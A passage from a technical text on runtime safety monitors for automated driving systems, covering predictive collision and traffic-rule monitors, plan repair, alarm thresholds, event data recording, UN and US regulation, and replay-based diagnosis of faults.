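The assumption-based monitors described earlier gain some time by excluding impossible futures, and Ferrando and colleagues do the same with a model engineers already have from the design stage. But once a violation is certain whatever the car does, it is too late to intervene. To allow intervention, a monitor has to predict what will happen if the car keeps to its current plan, while there is still time to change that plan. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (2026) proposes a logic suited to this, SplitLTL, in which one part of a requirement applies to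 what the monitor has observed and the other to predictions from another program.

### Where the predictions come from

#### Checking the planned path

A monitor can evaluate the formula on a future trace made up of the planner's trajectory and the predicted movements of other road users.

*Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) predicts collisions up to three seconds ahead. It assumes that the car follows its plan, that other vehicles keep their current steering and acceleration, and that pedestrians walk straight on at constant speed. Because prediction errors grow with time, it gradually enlarges the outlines of other vehicles, up to twice their size. It predicts a collision when outlines overlap. To reduce false alarms, it ignores the collision if the predicted moment of impact has moved later since the previous frame, because the car then appears to be avoiding it already.

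The prediction fails when someone does something new, for example if a pedestrian walking safely along the pavement turns round and steps off the kerb.

#### Computing everything others could do

A more cautious method computes every position that each road user could reach. A pedestrian who can run at 3 metres per second could be anywhere within 9 metres after three seconds. *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* (Aniculaesei and Elhajji, 2025) describes how Gao and colleagues compute such a region for each vehicle over a short period and check whether the regions overlap. If the car's plan avoids all of these regions and everybody stays within the assumed limits on speed and acceleration, no collision can happen in that period.

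The guarantee does not cover a cyclist who is faster than assumed or a person the perception system missed. In practice, the bigger problem is excessive caution. A car that had to avoid every position within 9 metres of every pedestrian could not drive down an ordinary shopping street. Engineers can predict less far ahead or assume that people obey some of the traffic rules, but each such assumption weakens the guarantee.

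The same mathematics can also show what the monitored car itself can still do. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) defines two times for a plan that breaks a rule. The time-to-violation is when the plan first breaks the rule. The time-to-comply is the last moment before that when the car can still switch to a plan that obeys it. Suppose a car at 50 km/h plans to drive through a red light 45 metres ahead. It will cross the line in 3.2 seconds, but it needs 16 metres to brake, so its time-to-comply is about 2.1 seconds. If detection, decision and brake delay take half a second, the intervention has to start within 1.6 seconds.

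Lin and colleagues' program keeps the original plan up to the time-to-comply and replaces the rest. A logic solver picks which parts of the rule to satisfy differently, reachability analysis finds the states the car can reach while obeying the rule, and an optimizer chooses a smooth path through them. On 150 scenarios from recorded German traffic, the repair took 114 milliseconds on average and less than 200 milliseconds in over 96% of cases. The program repaired 98.9% of stop-line violations but only 75% of violations of a right-of-way rule at intersections. Two methods that replanned the whole trajectory resolved about a third of the right-of-way violations. Lin and colleagues also drove a real car with the system, which corrected plans that ignored a stop line.

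Some of the failures were unavoidable because no lawful plan existed from the starting position. Others occurred because the program approximated the reachable states too loosely. Lin and colleagues conclude that the car needs a separate fail-safe for every such case.

#### Learning to forecast

A third option is to train a network to forecast the safety measure itself. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) does this for a lane-keeping system in the Udacity driving simulator. The car had to stay within 5 metres of the centre line. The network used the last three seconds of steering estimates and distances from the centre line, plus the weather, to forecast the distance over the next three seconds. It produced a range of possible values, so engineers could base the alarm on the middle of the range or on a more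 pessimistic value.

With the most accurate network, the middle forecast missed 56 violations on average and raised 13 false alarms. The 95th percentile missed 12 and raised 55 false alarms, and the 99.5th missed 2 and raised 97. The method assumes that the road will resemble the training data. The test did little to test this assumption, because the test data came from later parts of the same simulated drives as the training data.

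*ProbGuard* (2025) computes the probability that the car will stay safe and raises an alarm when that probability drops below a threshold. It reduces each moment of driving to a few true-or-false statements, such as "red light ahead" and "vehicle stopped", and bases the probability on how often one combination of these follows another in recorded drives. The calculation assumes that the future depends only on the current combination, so anything the statements leave out cannot affect the result.

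In seven simulated scenarios with Apollo, this monitor warned before every violation. With the threshold at 30%, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but in three scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. With the threshold at 70%, one warning came 39 seconds before a collision, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so the early warning doesn't show that it could predict the collision. The experiment used only 30 recorded drives per scenario, whereas a formal guarantee on the probabilities would have required between 185 and 1,016. Each check took about 100 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres.

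### REDriver: repairing the plan

*REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) checks the planned path and changes it if necessary. It sits between Apollo's planning and control software, so it can alter a plan without access to the planner's inner workings. It relies on the sensor data being accurate.

Engineers begin by writing the requirement in STL. In slightly shortened form, the Chinese rule for red lights is:

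G( red ∧ (distance to stop line < 2 ∨ distance to junction < 2) ∧ ¬turning right → F_[0,3] speed < 0.5 )

A car within 2 metres of the line or junction at a red light must therefore come almost to a standstill within three seconds, unless it is turning right. REDriver then turns the plan and the predicted surroundings into a trace. In the example that Sun and colleagues work through, the stop line and the junction are equally far away:

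| Time | Planned speed | Distance to the line | Light | Robustness up to this time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 7.01 m/s | 44.00 m | green | 42.00 |
| 2 s | 6.13 m/s | 30.66 m | yellow | 28.66 |
| 4 s | 5.44 m/s | 19.17 m | yellow | 17.17 |
| 6 s | 5.09 m/s | 8.15 m | yellow | 6.15 |
| 8 s | 3.89 m/s | −0.75 m | red | 0 |

For the first six seconds, the robustness is the distance minus 2 metres, because the rule does not apply until the car is within 2 metres. At 8 seconds the car is past the line and the light is red. The robustness is 0, which REDriver counts as a violation.

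REDriver does not wait for zero. It looks for the earliest time at which the robustness falls below a threshold θ, here 10, and finds it at 6 seconds. Next it calculates the gradient, which shows how much the robustness would change if one value in the plan changed slightly. Minimums and maximums have sharp corners where no gradient exists, so REDriver replaces them with smooth approximations. The maximum of x₁, …, xₘ becomes

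(1/a) ln(e^(a·x₁) + … + e^(a·xₘ)), with a = 10.

The gradient is 0.5 for each of the two distances and almost zero for speed. The car can't control the colour of the light, so REDriver changes the car's position. The shift is the missing robustness divided by the gradient, (10 − 6.15) / 0.5 = 7.7 metres. At 6 seconds, the car should be 15.85 metres from the line instead of 8.15. This raises the robustness to 13.85, more than the target of 10, because the shift lengthens both distances. If a shift lowers the robustness, REDriver halves it until the robustness rises.

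A car could not follow the repaired plan exactly. REDriver leaves all other values unchanged, so the car would have to average 1.7 metres per second between seconds 4 and 6 and 8.3 between seconds 6 and 8, while the plan still lists speeds of about 5. The car would still cross the line at 8 seconds. The method works only because Apollo keeps producing new plans and REDriver keeps correcting them, which pulls the car back a little each time. The repair by Lin and colleagues respects the car's dynamics but takes much longer to compute.

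#### Results in simulation

Sun and colleagues tested REDriver in the LGSVL simulator with Apollo 6.0 and 7.0, using scenarios in which Apollo was known to break Chinese traffic laws. REDriver raised the pass rate above half for rules on traffic lights, lane changes and one of two speed-limit rules. It could not enforce several others, such as the one on fog lights, because the simulator lacked the necessary features. The most detailed test concerned traffic lights, with 100 runs per setting. The table gives the share of runs in which Apollo 7.0 broke the law:

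| Junction | Apollo alone | REDriver, θ = 0 | REDriver, θ = 0.6 | REDriver, θ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 60% | 27% | 2% | 20% |
| Single-direction | 82% | 74% | 9% | 65% |
| T-junction | 55% | 59% | 45% | 57% |

Many of these violations were relatively mild. At the first two junctions, Apollo tended to hesitate at a green light, and REDriver made it drive on. At the T-junction, heavy traffic triggered Apollo's own stop command, which overrides REDriver's repairs.

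REDriver often acted too late with θ at 0 and interfered too often with θ at 1.0. At the single-direction junction, the share of plans it changed jumped from 4% at θ = 0.9 to 43% at θ = 1.0. Sun and colleagues explain that many good plans have a robustness of exactly 1. This is probably because colours and yes-or-no signals enter the formula as small whole numbers. The problem of mixed units has practical consequences here, because one threshold has to serve for distances, speeds and colours.

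Checking and repairing a plan took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12, about 6% of the time Apollo needed to produce the plan, so computing time is no obstacle. It is less clear whether the method prevents crashes. In *ProbGuard*'s comparison, REDriver's warnings in the two collision scenarios came between 0.4 and 1.7 seconds ahead, less than the 2.8 seconds budgeted above. *FixDrive* (2025) tested REDriver on Apollo 9.0, where it succeeded in 60% of runs in a yellow-light scenario and in none in several others, including one in which the car failed to yield to oncoming traffic.

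### At the amber light

Aniculaesei and Elhajji built a monitor for the decision whether to stop when the light turns amber. They define X_C as the shortest distance in which the car can stop safely and X_0 as the longest distance from which it can cross the intersection before amber ends. If X_0 is smaller than X_C, a car whose distance from the intersection is between the two is in the "dilemma zone", too close to stop safely and too far away to cross in time.

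For illustration, let amber last 3 seconds and the intersection be 15 metres deep. At 50 km/h the car covers 41.7 metres during amber, so X_0 is 26.7 metres. With gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared and half a second of delay, X_C is 39.1 metres. A car 33 metres away is in the dilemma zone. The monitor's three requirements, in LTL, tell it what to do:

- G( (red ∨ amber) ∧ distance = X_C → X gentle braking )
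- G( light has just turned amber ∧ X_0 < distance < X_C → X emergency braking )
- G( light has just turned amber ∧ distance ≤ X_0 → X drive on )

Emergency braking solves the dilemma only if X_C is calculated for gentle braking. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 23 metres to stop, so it can stop from 33 metres away. If X_C were the distance for the hardest possible braking, the car would have to make a stop under the second requirement that it could not make.

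The first formula has a flaw of the kind discussed earlier. A sampled distance may jump from 39.5 to 38.8 metres without equalling 39.1, and the formula would then never apply. Aniculaesei and Elhajji's program uses an inequality with a tolerance instead, so it can apply the requirement even when no sample is exactly 39.1.

They tested the monitor in the AirSim simulator, with 100 runs towards a red light on straight roads at 30, 50 and 70 km/h, using a manual driving system in place of the ADS. The monitor reacted within 40 to 65 milliseconds, and the car never broke the law. But approaching a red light is easier than handling a light that turns amber when the car is already close, so the runs are weak evidence about the dilemma zone. In the run they describe in detail, the car also switched to emergency braking for a red light that it had detected in good time, although their first requirement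 calls for gentle braking.

A second test placed the car at 27 distances from the lights. The car detected the relevant light every time up to 76 metres and never beyond, and its distance estimates were correct to within 0.4 metres. Within 25 metres it also mistook other lanes' lights for its own, one or two of them at 20 to 25 metres and three or four at less than 10. If a car brakes hard for another lane's red light while its own is green, the car behind could hit it.

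### Braking, handing over and stopping

Early prediction is valuable partly because it lets the car brake gently, which reduces the risk of being hit from behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, the second is one second (13.9 metres) behind the first, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the first car brakes at 6 m/s² and the second then brakes equally hard, they collide, because the second driver would have needed a gap of 20.8 metres. If the first car brakes at 3 m/s² and the second still brakes at 6 m/s², the second stops without touching it. Braking at 3 m/s² doubles the first car's braking distance, however, so the alarm has to come about 1.2 seconds earlier.

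Instead of just braking, the car can hand over to a simpler controller. Argus passes control to a program that steers around stationary obstacles and sets the speed with a standard car-following formula. It does this only when enough of the most recent checks show a hazard, so that a single bad frame doesn't trigger a takeover. It returns control once the original system's plans have looked safe for several checks in a row. Without this delay, control could switch back and forth several times a second.

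Wang and colleagues tested Argus on 220 hazardous routes in the CARLA simulator with three driving systems, each a single neural network. Argus cut collisions per kilometre by 51% on average. For one system, UniAD, the rate fell from 10.7 to 4.9. These systems drive far worse than anything on public roads, which makes them easier to improve. When the simulator supplied the true positions of everything nearby, UniAD still had 3.9 collisions per kilometre, so perception errors explain only a small part of the remaining collisions.

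Argus comes with a proof that, given accurate perception and dynamics, its fallback controller never hits the vehicle ahead and never stalls. Stalls still occurred in the runs that used true positions, so one of the proof's assumptions evidently failed even in the simulator. The car-following formula uses a braking rate of 20 metres per second squared, about twice what ordinary tyres can achieve on dry asphalt, so a real car with these settings would follow too closely.

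As a last resort, a car can stop, but stopping on a level crossing or in a motorway lane creates a new hazard. Argus therefore treats standing still anywhere other than at a stop sign or red light as a hazard. It reduced such stalls by 75%, more than it reduced collisions. Aniculaesei and Elhajji suggest that a car with a fault should drive slowly to the shoulder. That requires working steering and a clear view of the surroundings, and pulling over can itself do harm, as in the Cruise crash of October 2023.

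### When to raise the alarm

Every predictive monitor has a threshold, and moving it trades missed hazards against false alarms. As an invented example, suppose a fleet performs 10,000 merges, of which 100 would become dangerous without intervention. One in 10 missed hazards leads to a crash, as does one in 200 needless emergency brakings. Justified interventions always succeed.

| Alarm if the predicted gap is below | Hazards missed | False alarms | Crashes from misses | Crashes from needless braking | All crashes |
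|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 40 | 10 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| 10 m | 10 | 99 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 15 m | 2 | 990 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 |

Without a monitor there would be 10 crashes, so all three settings help, and 10 metres is best. Even at 10 metres, only 90 of 189 alarms are justified, because safe merges are much more common than dangerous ones. At 15 metres, 98 of 1,088 are justified.

The best setting depends on how bad each kind of crash is. If a missed hazard does ten times as much harm as a rear-end collision, the weighted totals are 40 for 5 metres, 10.5 for 10 metres and 7 for 15 metres, so the most cautious setting is best. Sharifi and colleagues similarly score forecasts with a measure that gives much more weight to misses, arguing that false alarms mostly cause inconvenience. This is fair for an aircraft taxiing on a runway, one of their examples, but much less convincing for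 a car that brakes hard in dense traffic.

Which setting is better also depends on what the alarm triggers. If the car responds by braking gently, and only one false alarm in 5,000 then leads to a crash, there are 0.4 crashes in total with the 15-metre setting and 1.0 with the 10-metre setting. A car can also have an early threshold for easing off the accelerator or braking lightly and a later one for emergency braking. The early alarm can then be wrong quite often without doing much damage, and the late one has fewer hazards left to catch.

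## Recording abnormalities

An intervention deals with only one merge. To prevent another late recovery, engineers need to find out why this one happened, and they may have to do so weeks later without having been in the car. The car therefore has to store the evidence, but it produces far too much data to store all of it.

### What a record contains

Take the car that failed to restore its gap behind the slower van. A bare entry, "violated at second 5", would tell an engineer almost nothing. A useful record holds much more:

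| Content | In the example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, with its version and thresholds | three-second limit, two-second gap | check whether the rule itself was sensible |
| Time window | seconds 2 to 5 | find the relevant part of the drive |
| Robustness over time | margins of −1, −3, −2 and −1 metres | see that the car was recovering, but too slowly |
| Raw sensor data | camera, lidar and radar, from before the shortfall to after the verdict | find out where the van really was |
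| Outputs of each component | object list, predicted paths, planned speeds, commanded and measured braking | find the part that acted late |
| Versions | software, map, sensor calibration | replay the event with the same system |
| Human and remote input | none | rule out a person as the cause |

The record needs both raw data and component outputs. If it held only the object list, a van that perception had placed two metres too close would look like a real violation. With raw data alone, engineers would have to rerun the software and hope that it repeated its original decisions. A car that runs on a single network has few intermediate outputs to store. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN papers on vehicle rules, Japan raised concerns about such systems at a UN working group in October 2026, including poor reproducibility and the difficulty of finding root causes after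 accidents.

All parts of the record also need a common clock. At 30 metres per second, a 0.1-second difference between the camera and lidar clocks shifts the apparent position of a stationary object by 3 metres, which is more than the car's shortfall at second 5.

At the same meeting, the United Kingdom pointed out that the new UN rules do not require a record of "remote termination", in which someone disables the automated driving features from a distance. Without a record of the command, an engineer who found a car stopped in a lane could spend days looking for a fault in the planner.

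### The rolling buffer

The cause of a violation precedes the monitor's report, so the car records continuously into a rolling buffer, a fixed-length memory in which the newest data overwrite the oldest. When triggered, the car copies the buffer to permanent storage and keeps recording for some seconds. Event data recorders, which save speed, braking and similar values around a crash, already work this way. The rules for them on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, use the term "capture" for the process and describe a temporary store that the recorder updates at regular intervals.

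The formula determines how long the buffer has to be. With the van formula, the verdict can come three seconds after the gap becomes too short, or eight seconds after with the stricter version. The new UN rules require images from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it, according to a May 2026 amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). This window is reasonable for a collision, which a car detects at once, but with the stricter van formula the images could begin a second after the gap became too short. A buffer should cover the formula's time horizon plus the time a cause takes to develop, so 20 seconds would be safer here.

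Permanent memory also wears out with repeated writing. A July 2026 proposal for heavy-vehicle recorders, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, addresses this for vehicles that stop often. After one frequent kind of trigger, the recorder would keep the data only in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. It would save the data permanently if another trigger followed or someone turned off the master switch. This reduces wear, but in a crash the second trigger must work before the power is cut.

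### How much data

Suppose a car has eight cameras, each producing 1 megabyte per second after compression, a lidar producing 20, and radar and internal outputs adding 2. The car produces 30 megabytes per second in total and drives 16 hours a day. Each record runs from 20 seconds before the trigger to 10 seconds after.

| What the car keeps | One car, per day | 1,000 cars, per day |
|---|---|---|
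| Everything | 1.7 terabytes | 1.7 petabytes |
| 20 full records of 30 seconds | 18 gigabytes | 18 terabytes |
| 20 records of 14 seconds, cameras only | 2.2 gigabytes | 2.2 terabytes |
| The monitor's trace, all day (60 signals, 85 samples per second) | 2.4 gigabytes | 2.4 terabytes |

Twenty full records take up about 1% of the day's data, and the rolling buffer needs only 600 megabytes. Keeping the whole trace, as in the last row, gives the most benefit for the storage it uses. A company that does so can write a new formula later and check it against every kilometre already driven, if the trace includes the necessary signals. However, it cannot use the trace to find a van that the perception system missed.

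Saving only camera images takes even less storage, but it leaves no independent measurement of distance. According to Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (2026), the outline of a conference talk, the recorders that regulators require are expected to be limited mainly to cameras, partly because of data volume. The outline describes the necessary image resolution as an open question. Halving the width and height of an image removes about three quarters of its pixels, but it also shrinks a distant pedestrian from 20 pixels tall to 10, and an investigator may no longer be able to tell which way the pedestrian was facing.

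### Choosing the triggers

The obvious trigger for a recording is a violated formula, which also gives a precise description of what went wrong. This trigger misses any abnormality that no formula covers. Recording when robustness is low also captures near misses, such as a gap that the car restored with half a metre to spare. The robustness threshold must be chosen as carefully as one for an intervention, though a false alarm takes up only storage and an engineer's attention.

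Disagreement between components can reveal errors that don't violate the formula. If lidar detects something solid where the object list shows nothing, the car should save the data, regardless of which is right.

A hard-braking trigger depends on neither the formulas nor the object list, but hard braking is very common and often the correct response. OICA and CLEPA, which represent carmakers and their suppliers, argue in GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) that sudden deceleration is an unreliable sign of a crash and too sensitive a trigger for storing data over several months. They prefer a detected collision, combined with an airbag-type signal or a new trigger. Their argument is sound for a recorder meant to document crashes. A fleet operator looking for late reactions would lose many of its best examples if it stored data only after collisions,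 and it can upload the records each night to free up storage.

A driver who takes over has noticed a problem that the engineers may never have thought of. But cautious test drivers take over more often than bold ones. Robotaxis have no driver, so calls to remote staff have to be recorded instead of takeovers.

Time to collision is a possible compromise between waiting for a crash and recording every hard stop. The European Commission proposed it as a recording trigger in November 2025, according to the list of papers in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. In October 2026 the Commission presented a test of such indicators on SHRP2, a large American study of ordinary drivers, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs gives an area under the curve of 0.883 for following distance and 0.832 for time to collision. If one picks a crash and a stretch of normal driving at random,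 the crash has the more dangerous following distance about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Normal driving is far more common than crashing, so even an indicator this good can produce many false alarms. It might, for instance, catch 80% of crashes at a threshold that also flags 20% of normal minutes. In a 16-hour day of driving, it would record 192 uneventful minutes per car. A time-to-collision or distance trigger therefore needs either a much stricter threshold, which misses more crashes, or a good way of sorting the recordings.

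### Ranking and grouping

One fault can fill the record store. If a badly marked roadworks site confuses every passing car, a fleet may send in 4,000 nearly identical records in a week, making a single record of a missed cyclist hard to find.

The car can merge the violations from one long shortfall into a single event. A central program can then group events that share the same formula, place, software version and component that first behaved unexpectedly. For each group, it keeps the count, a few of the worst cases and a random selection. If there is room for 10 random records, the program keeps the first 10. It then stores each later record with probability 10/n, where n is the record's number, and deletes one of the old ones at random whenever it stores a new one. After 4,000 records, each has the same 10 in 4,000 chance of still being stored. The method works without the total being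 known in advance.

The random selection guards against mistakes in grouping. Two late recoveries at the same place may look alike even though perception was slow in one and the planner braked too gently in the other. If engineers saw only the worst cases, they might fix one fault and mark both recoveries as resolved.

Robustness alone is a poor basis for ranking records because its values have mixed units. Speed, the presence of a pedestrian and the rarity of the event are better reasons to put a record near the top. A fault that appears for the first time after a software update also deserves an early look, even if it was harmless.

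### What the archive leaves out

The archive contains only what the triggers could detect, however well engineers sort it. Pedestrians whom the perception system never reports are missing from it, so the car will appear to handle them well. This is selection bias, and adding more records from the same triggers does not reduce it.

The simplest remedy is for the car to save random stretches of driving, which people or slower, more powerful software then examine. This works for common faults. If the monitor misses one violation per 1,000 km and each clip covers 1 km, the 3/r rule from release testing applies, and 3,000 clips give a 95% chance of including at least one missed violation. Viewing them at a minute per clip takes 50 hours. For a fault that occurs once per million kilometres, it would take 50,000 hours.

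Recording rare faults requires sources of information that do not depend on the car. For example, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars passing stopped buses. Complaints from residents and police can reveal problems that engineers did not think to write rules for, although these complaints come mostly from busy places. Crash reports are hard to overlook, but they are available only after the harm has occurred.

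An outside source also helps estimate how many events the monitor misses. Suppose the monitor finds 80 illegal passes, street cameras find 50, and 40 passes appear in both sets. The monitor caught 40 of the cameras' 50, or 80%. If it caught 80% of all illegal passes, there were 100 in total. The two sources together found 90, so both missed about 10. This estimate assumes that an event caught by one source is no more likely to be caught by the other. If both work poorly in the dark, they will tend to miss the same night-time passes, and the true total will be above 100.

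### Counts need a denominator

A count of violations also says little until one knows how much driving produced it. Here are two invented fleets:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Late recoveries after a cut-in | 60 | 30 |
| Distance | 300,000 km | 60,000 km |
| Cut-ins | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| Late recoveries per 1,000 km | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Late recoveries per 1,000 cut-ins | 5 | 3 |

Fleet A has twice as many late recoveries as the other fleet, but fewer per kilometre and more per cut-in. It drives on emptier roads and responds worse when another vehicle merges in front of it. Engineers who want to improve the response should therefore use the rate per cut-in, while a city that wants to know how often the cars cause trouble should use the rate per kilometre.

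Dividing by encounters can also hide a fault. A car that drives too slowly in the fast lane leads more drivers to cut in, and each cut-in it handles well improves its score. Publishing both rates is therefore best.

To calculate the share of merges that violate a requirement, the car also has to count the merges that went well, because violation triggers don't record them. A counter takes almost no memory. The count should be stored with the software version and the trigger settings, because raising the robustness threshold from 0 to 2 metres increases the number of records even if the cars drive the same way.

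### What the law requires

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two parallel texts on ADSs. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicle types before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is also open to countries without such approval, such as the United States. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk, monitor and report its performance after release, and fit a data storage system. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that they must report "critical and significant occurrences".

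According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the recorder logs time-stamped events, such as switching the system on or off, leaving the ODD and falling back to a safer state. It also saves continuous motion and sensor data around a trigger such as a collision. These records cover several rows of the table at the start of this section, but not the violated formula or its robustness.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the agreement six months to object. The regulation will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month. The global technical regulation does not bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own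 process for adopting all or part of the text, and can decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

The definitions still need work. The British paper of October 2026 calls the wording of "critical occurrence" logically inconsistent and lists undefined units and computations. The European Commission has proposed measurable criteria for the classes of occurrence, as well as indicators that register near misses. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would delete a "reduction in safety margins" from the explanation of what counts as a reportable performance issue. A rise in late recoveries without crashes is such a reduction, so the deletion would make it less clear whether a manufacturer has to report such a rise.

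The EU has had its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, covering uses such as shuttles in a fixed area and automated valet parking. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, tests alone are not enough for systems this complex. Manufacturers must therefore also document that the ADS is free of unreasonable risks throughout its lifetime, and operate a safety management system. The rules include data recording and in-service reporting.

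GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal for sharing incident reports between countries under UN Regulation No. 157, a separate regulation on automated lane keeping. The manufacturer would report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle, and the authority would have to enter them in a shared, secure database within 14 days.

In the United States, the main federal duty comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order on crash reporting. The version that took effect in June 2025 applies if the ADS was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash. The company has five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It must report lesser crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Companies don't have to report near misses under the order, so a fleet's vehicles could restore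 their gaps late every day without any of it being reported. NHTSA is also rewriting its voluntary guidance on ADSs, which may include a chapter on data recording and reporting.

None of these rules obliges anyone to write requirements in temporal logic. In March 2026, a co-chair of the group that drafted the UN texts explained that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. A company can still use temporal-logic monitors as evidence in its safety case.

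### Who may see the records

The argument for disclosure is that outsiders cannot judge a fleet from numbers its operator has selected. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, says in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the "true test" of these systems will be operational experience, and calls for close monitoring of real-world performance. Disclosure could also let other companies learn from a fault before their own cars repeat it. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* expects the rules to give public bodies "unprecedented, harmonised data access". That seems optimistic. Draft guidance in another part of GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says that recorder data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, but this does not give public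 bodies, such as cities, the right to retrieve the data.

Companies object that a full record reveals how their planner works. Planned paths and predictions from thousands of difficult merges would be useful to a competitor, so it is reasonable to restrict raw records to regulators and investigators. But a late-recovery rate per 1,000 cut-ins reveals very little about the design, so secrecy is a poor reason to withhold such rates. Confidentiality can also remove the most useful parts of a record. Under the American order, companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version and the description of the crash, and without the version, outsiders cannot tell whether an update helped.

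A second objection, and a danger for voluntary monitoring, is that companies will record less if each record may end up in court. A legal duty to record a minimum removes that choice for crashes, but not for near misses, which provide most of the lessons. The Commission's proposed confidentiality rules for shared monitoring data may help, if they keep the details of a report confidential but not its existence.

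Recordings can affect the privacy of people who never agreed to be recorded. Fourteen seconds of video can show faces, number plates and who was entering a clinic, and a series of time-stamped locations reveals where a passenger lives. The older rules for event data recorders protect privacy by excluding the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time. An ADS recorder has to include the time and place, because investigators need them to match a record to the right map version or to footage from a street camera. The draft guidance therefore restricts access to the time stamps instead of excluding them. Engineers can also blur faces in copies for general use, keep the unblurred original under separate control, and delete routine samples after a few weeks. However, blurring can hide whether a pedestrian was looking at the car.

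## Turning recorded abnormalities into design changes

The record of the late recovery behind the slower van shows that the car missed its three-second limit, but not whether the fault lies in the car, the formula or the monitor. Before choosing a remedy, the engineer has to confirm that the event happened, replay it and isolate the cause.

### Confirming and reproducing the event

At second 5, the gap was only 1 metre too short, so the engineer first measures it again in the raw lidar data. Perception may have placed the van too close, in which case the car met its deadline.

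The engineer also has to work out how many separate events the reported violations represent. In *Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Platforms*, Awaad, Elged and colleagues deliberately put errors into Apollo's planning code and ran it in the CARLA simulator with a temporal-logic monitor. Doubling the speed limit that the planner looked up led to 227 reported violations in a two-minute drive. In two other runs the car hit the vehicle ahead once, but the monitor reported many collision violations because the rule stayed broken until the car had driven far enough without another collision. A team that ranked faults by these counts would mostly be ranking them by how long the rules stayed broken.

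Next, the engineer runs the same software version on the recorded sensor data to see whether the late recovery recurs. It may not, because the timing between programs varies slightly from run to run. *FixDrive* repeated every simulation 20 times for a similar reason. An intermittent failure also makes a fix hard to judge. If the late recovery recurs in only 20% of replays, five replays in a row will be clean 33% of the time even without a fix. It takes 14 clean replays in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

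### Swapping in the right answer

Once the failure recurs reliably, the engineer can replace the output of one component with the correct answer and leave the others alone. Suppose the van was slowing down for an exit, while the prediction software expected it to keep its speed:

| What the replay uses | Car starts braking | Margin at second 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything as recorded | 2.0 s | −1 m |
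| True positions and speeds | 2.0 s | −1 m |
| True positions and speeds, and the path the van really took | 1.7 s | +2 m |

Correcting perception does not change the result, but correcting the prediction makes the car start braking 0.3 seconds earlier, at 2 metres per second squared. By second 5, the car is 0.6 metres per second slower, which shortens a two-second safe distance by 1.2 metres, and it has travelled 1.9 metres less. This is enough to meet the deadline, so the engineer looks at prediction first.

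Wang, Cheng and colleagues (*MoDitector*, 2025) tested this method on Pylot, an open-source ADS, in CARLA. They searched for collisions in which exactly one component had made an error shortly before the impact, then reran each collision with that component's output corrected from its first error onwards. Correct perception prevented 89.2% of the collisions they had attributed to perception, and correct prediction prevented 89.3% of those attributed to prediction. In the rest, later components still made unsafe decisions despite the correct input. A component may therefore be at fault even if correcting its output doesn't prevent the crash, because a later component may also have a weakness.

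The success rate for planning and control was 100%, but this figure is much less informative. There is no single correct plan to swap in, so the researchers used immediate braking instead. Braking would also prevent many collisions that began with a perception error, so its success does not establish that the planner was at fault.

Many failures can't be traced to a single component. When Wang and colleagues ran two older test generators on Pylot, 47 of the 98 failures from one and 190 of the 265 from the other did not meet their one-component criterion. For such failures, the engineer has to replace several components' outputs with correct ones at once. Four components give 15 combinations. At about three minutes per simulation, roughly what the *MoDitector* runs took, a computer can try them all in about 45 minutes.

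Most errors in the record are harmless, so an engineer who skips this work and fixes the first error they find will often change something that did not contribute to the event. In the same study, prediction errors of 0.1 metres led to a system failure about 1% of the time, and errors of 1 metre did so 45% of the time.

Researchers have automated parts of the search. *ACAV* (2024) searches accident recordings for causal events such as a wrong trajectory prediction. On accidents that its developers caused by injecting faults, its recall was 96% for prediction and 83% for planning. It may help little when another vehicle hits the car from behind, because the tested ADS mainly considered vehicles in front when planning. *ROCAS* (2024) changes both the scene and the software's settings to find the object that triggered an accident and the setting that made the car vulnerable to it. On the van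 record, such a search might remove the van, then vary the braking limit, to find which changes prevent the late recovery.

### Where replay misleads

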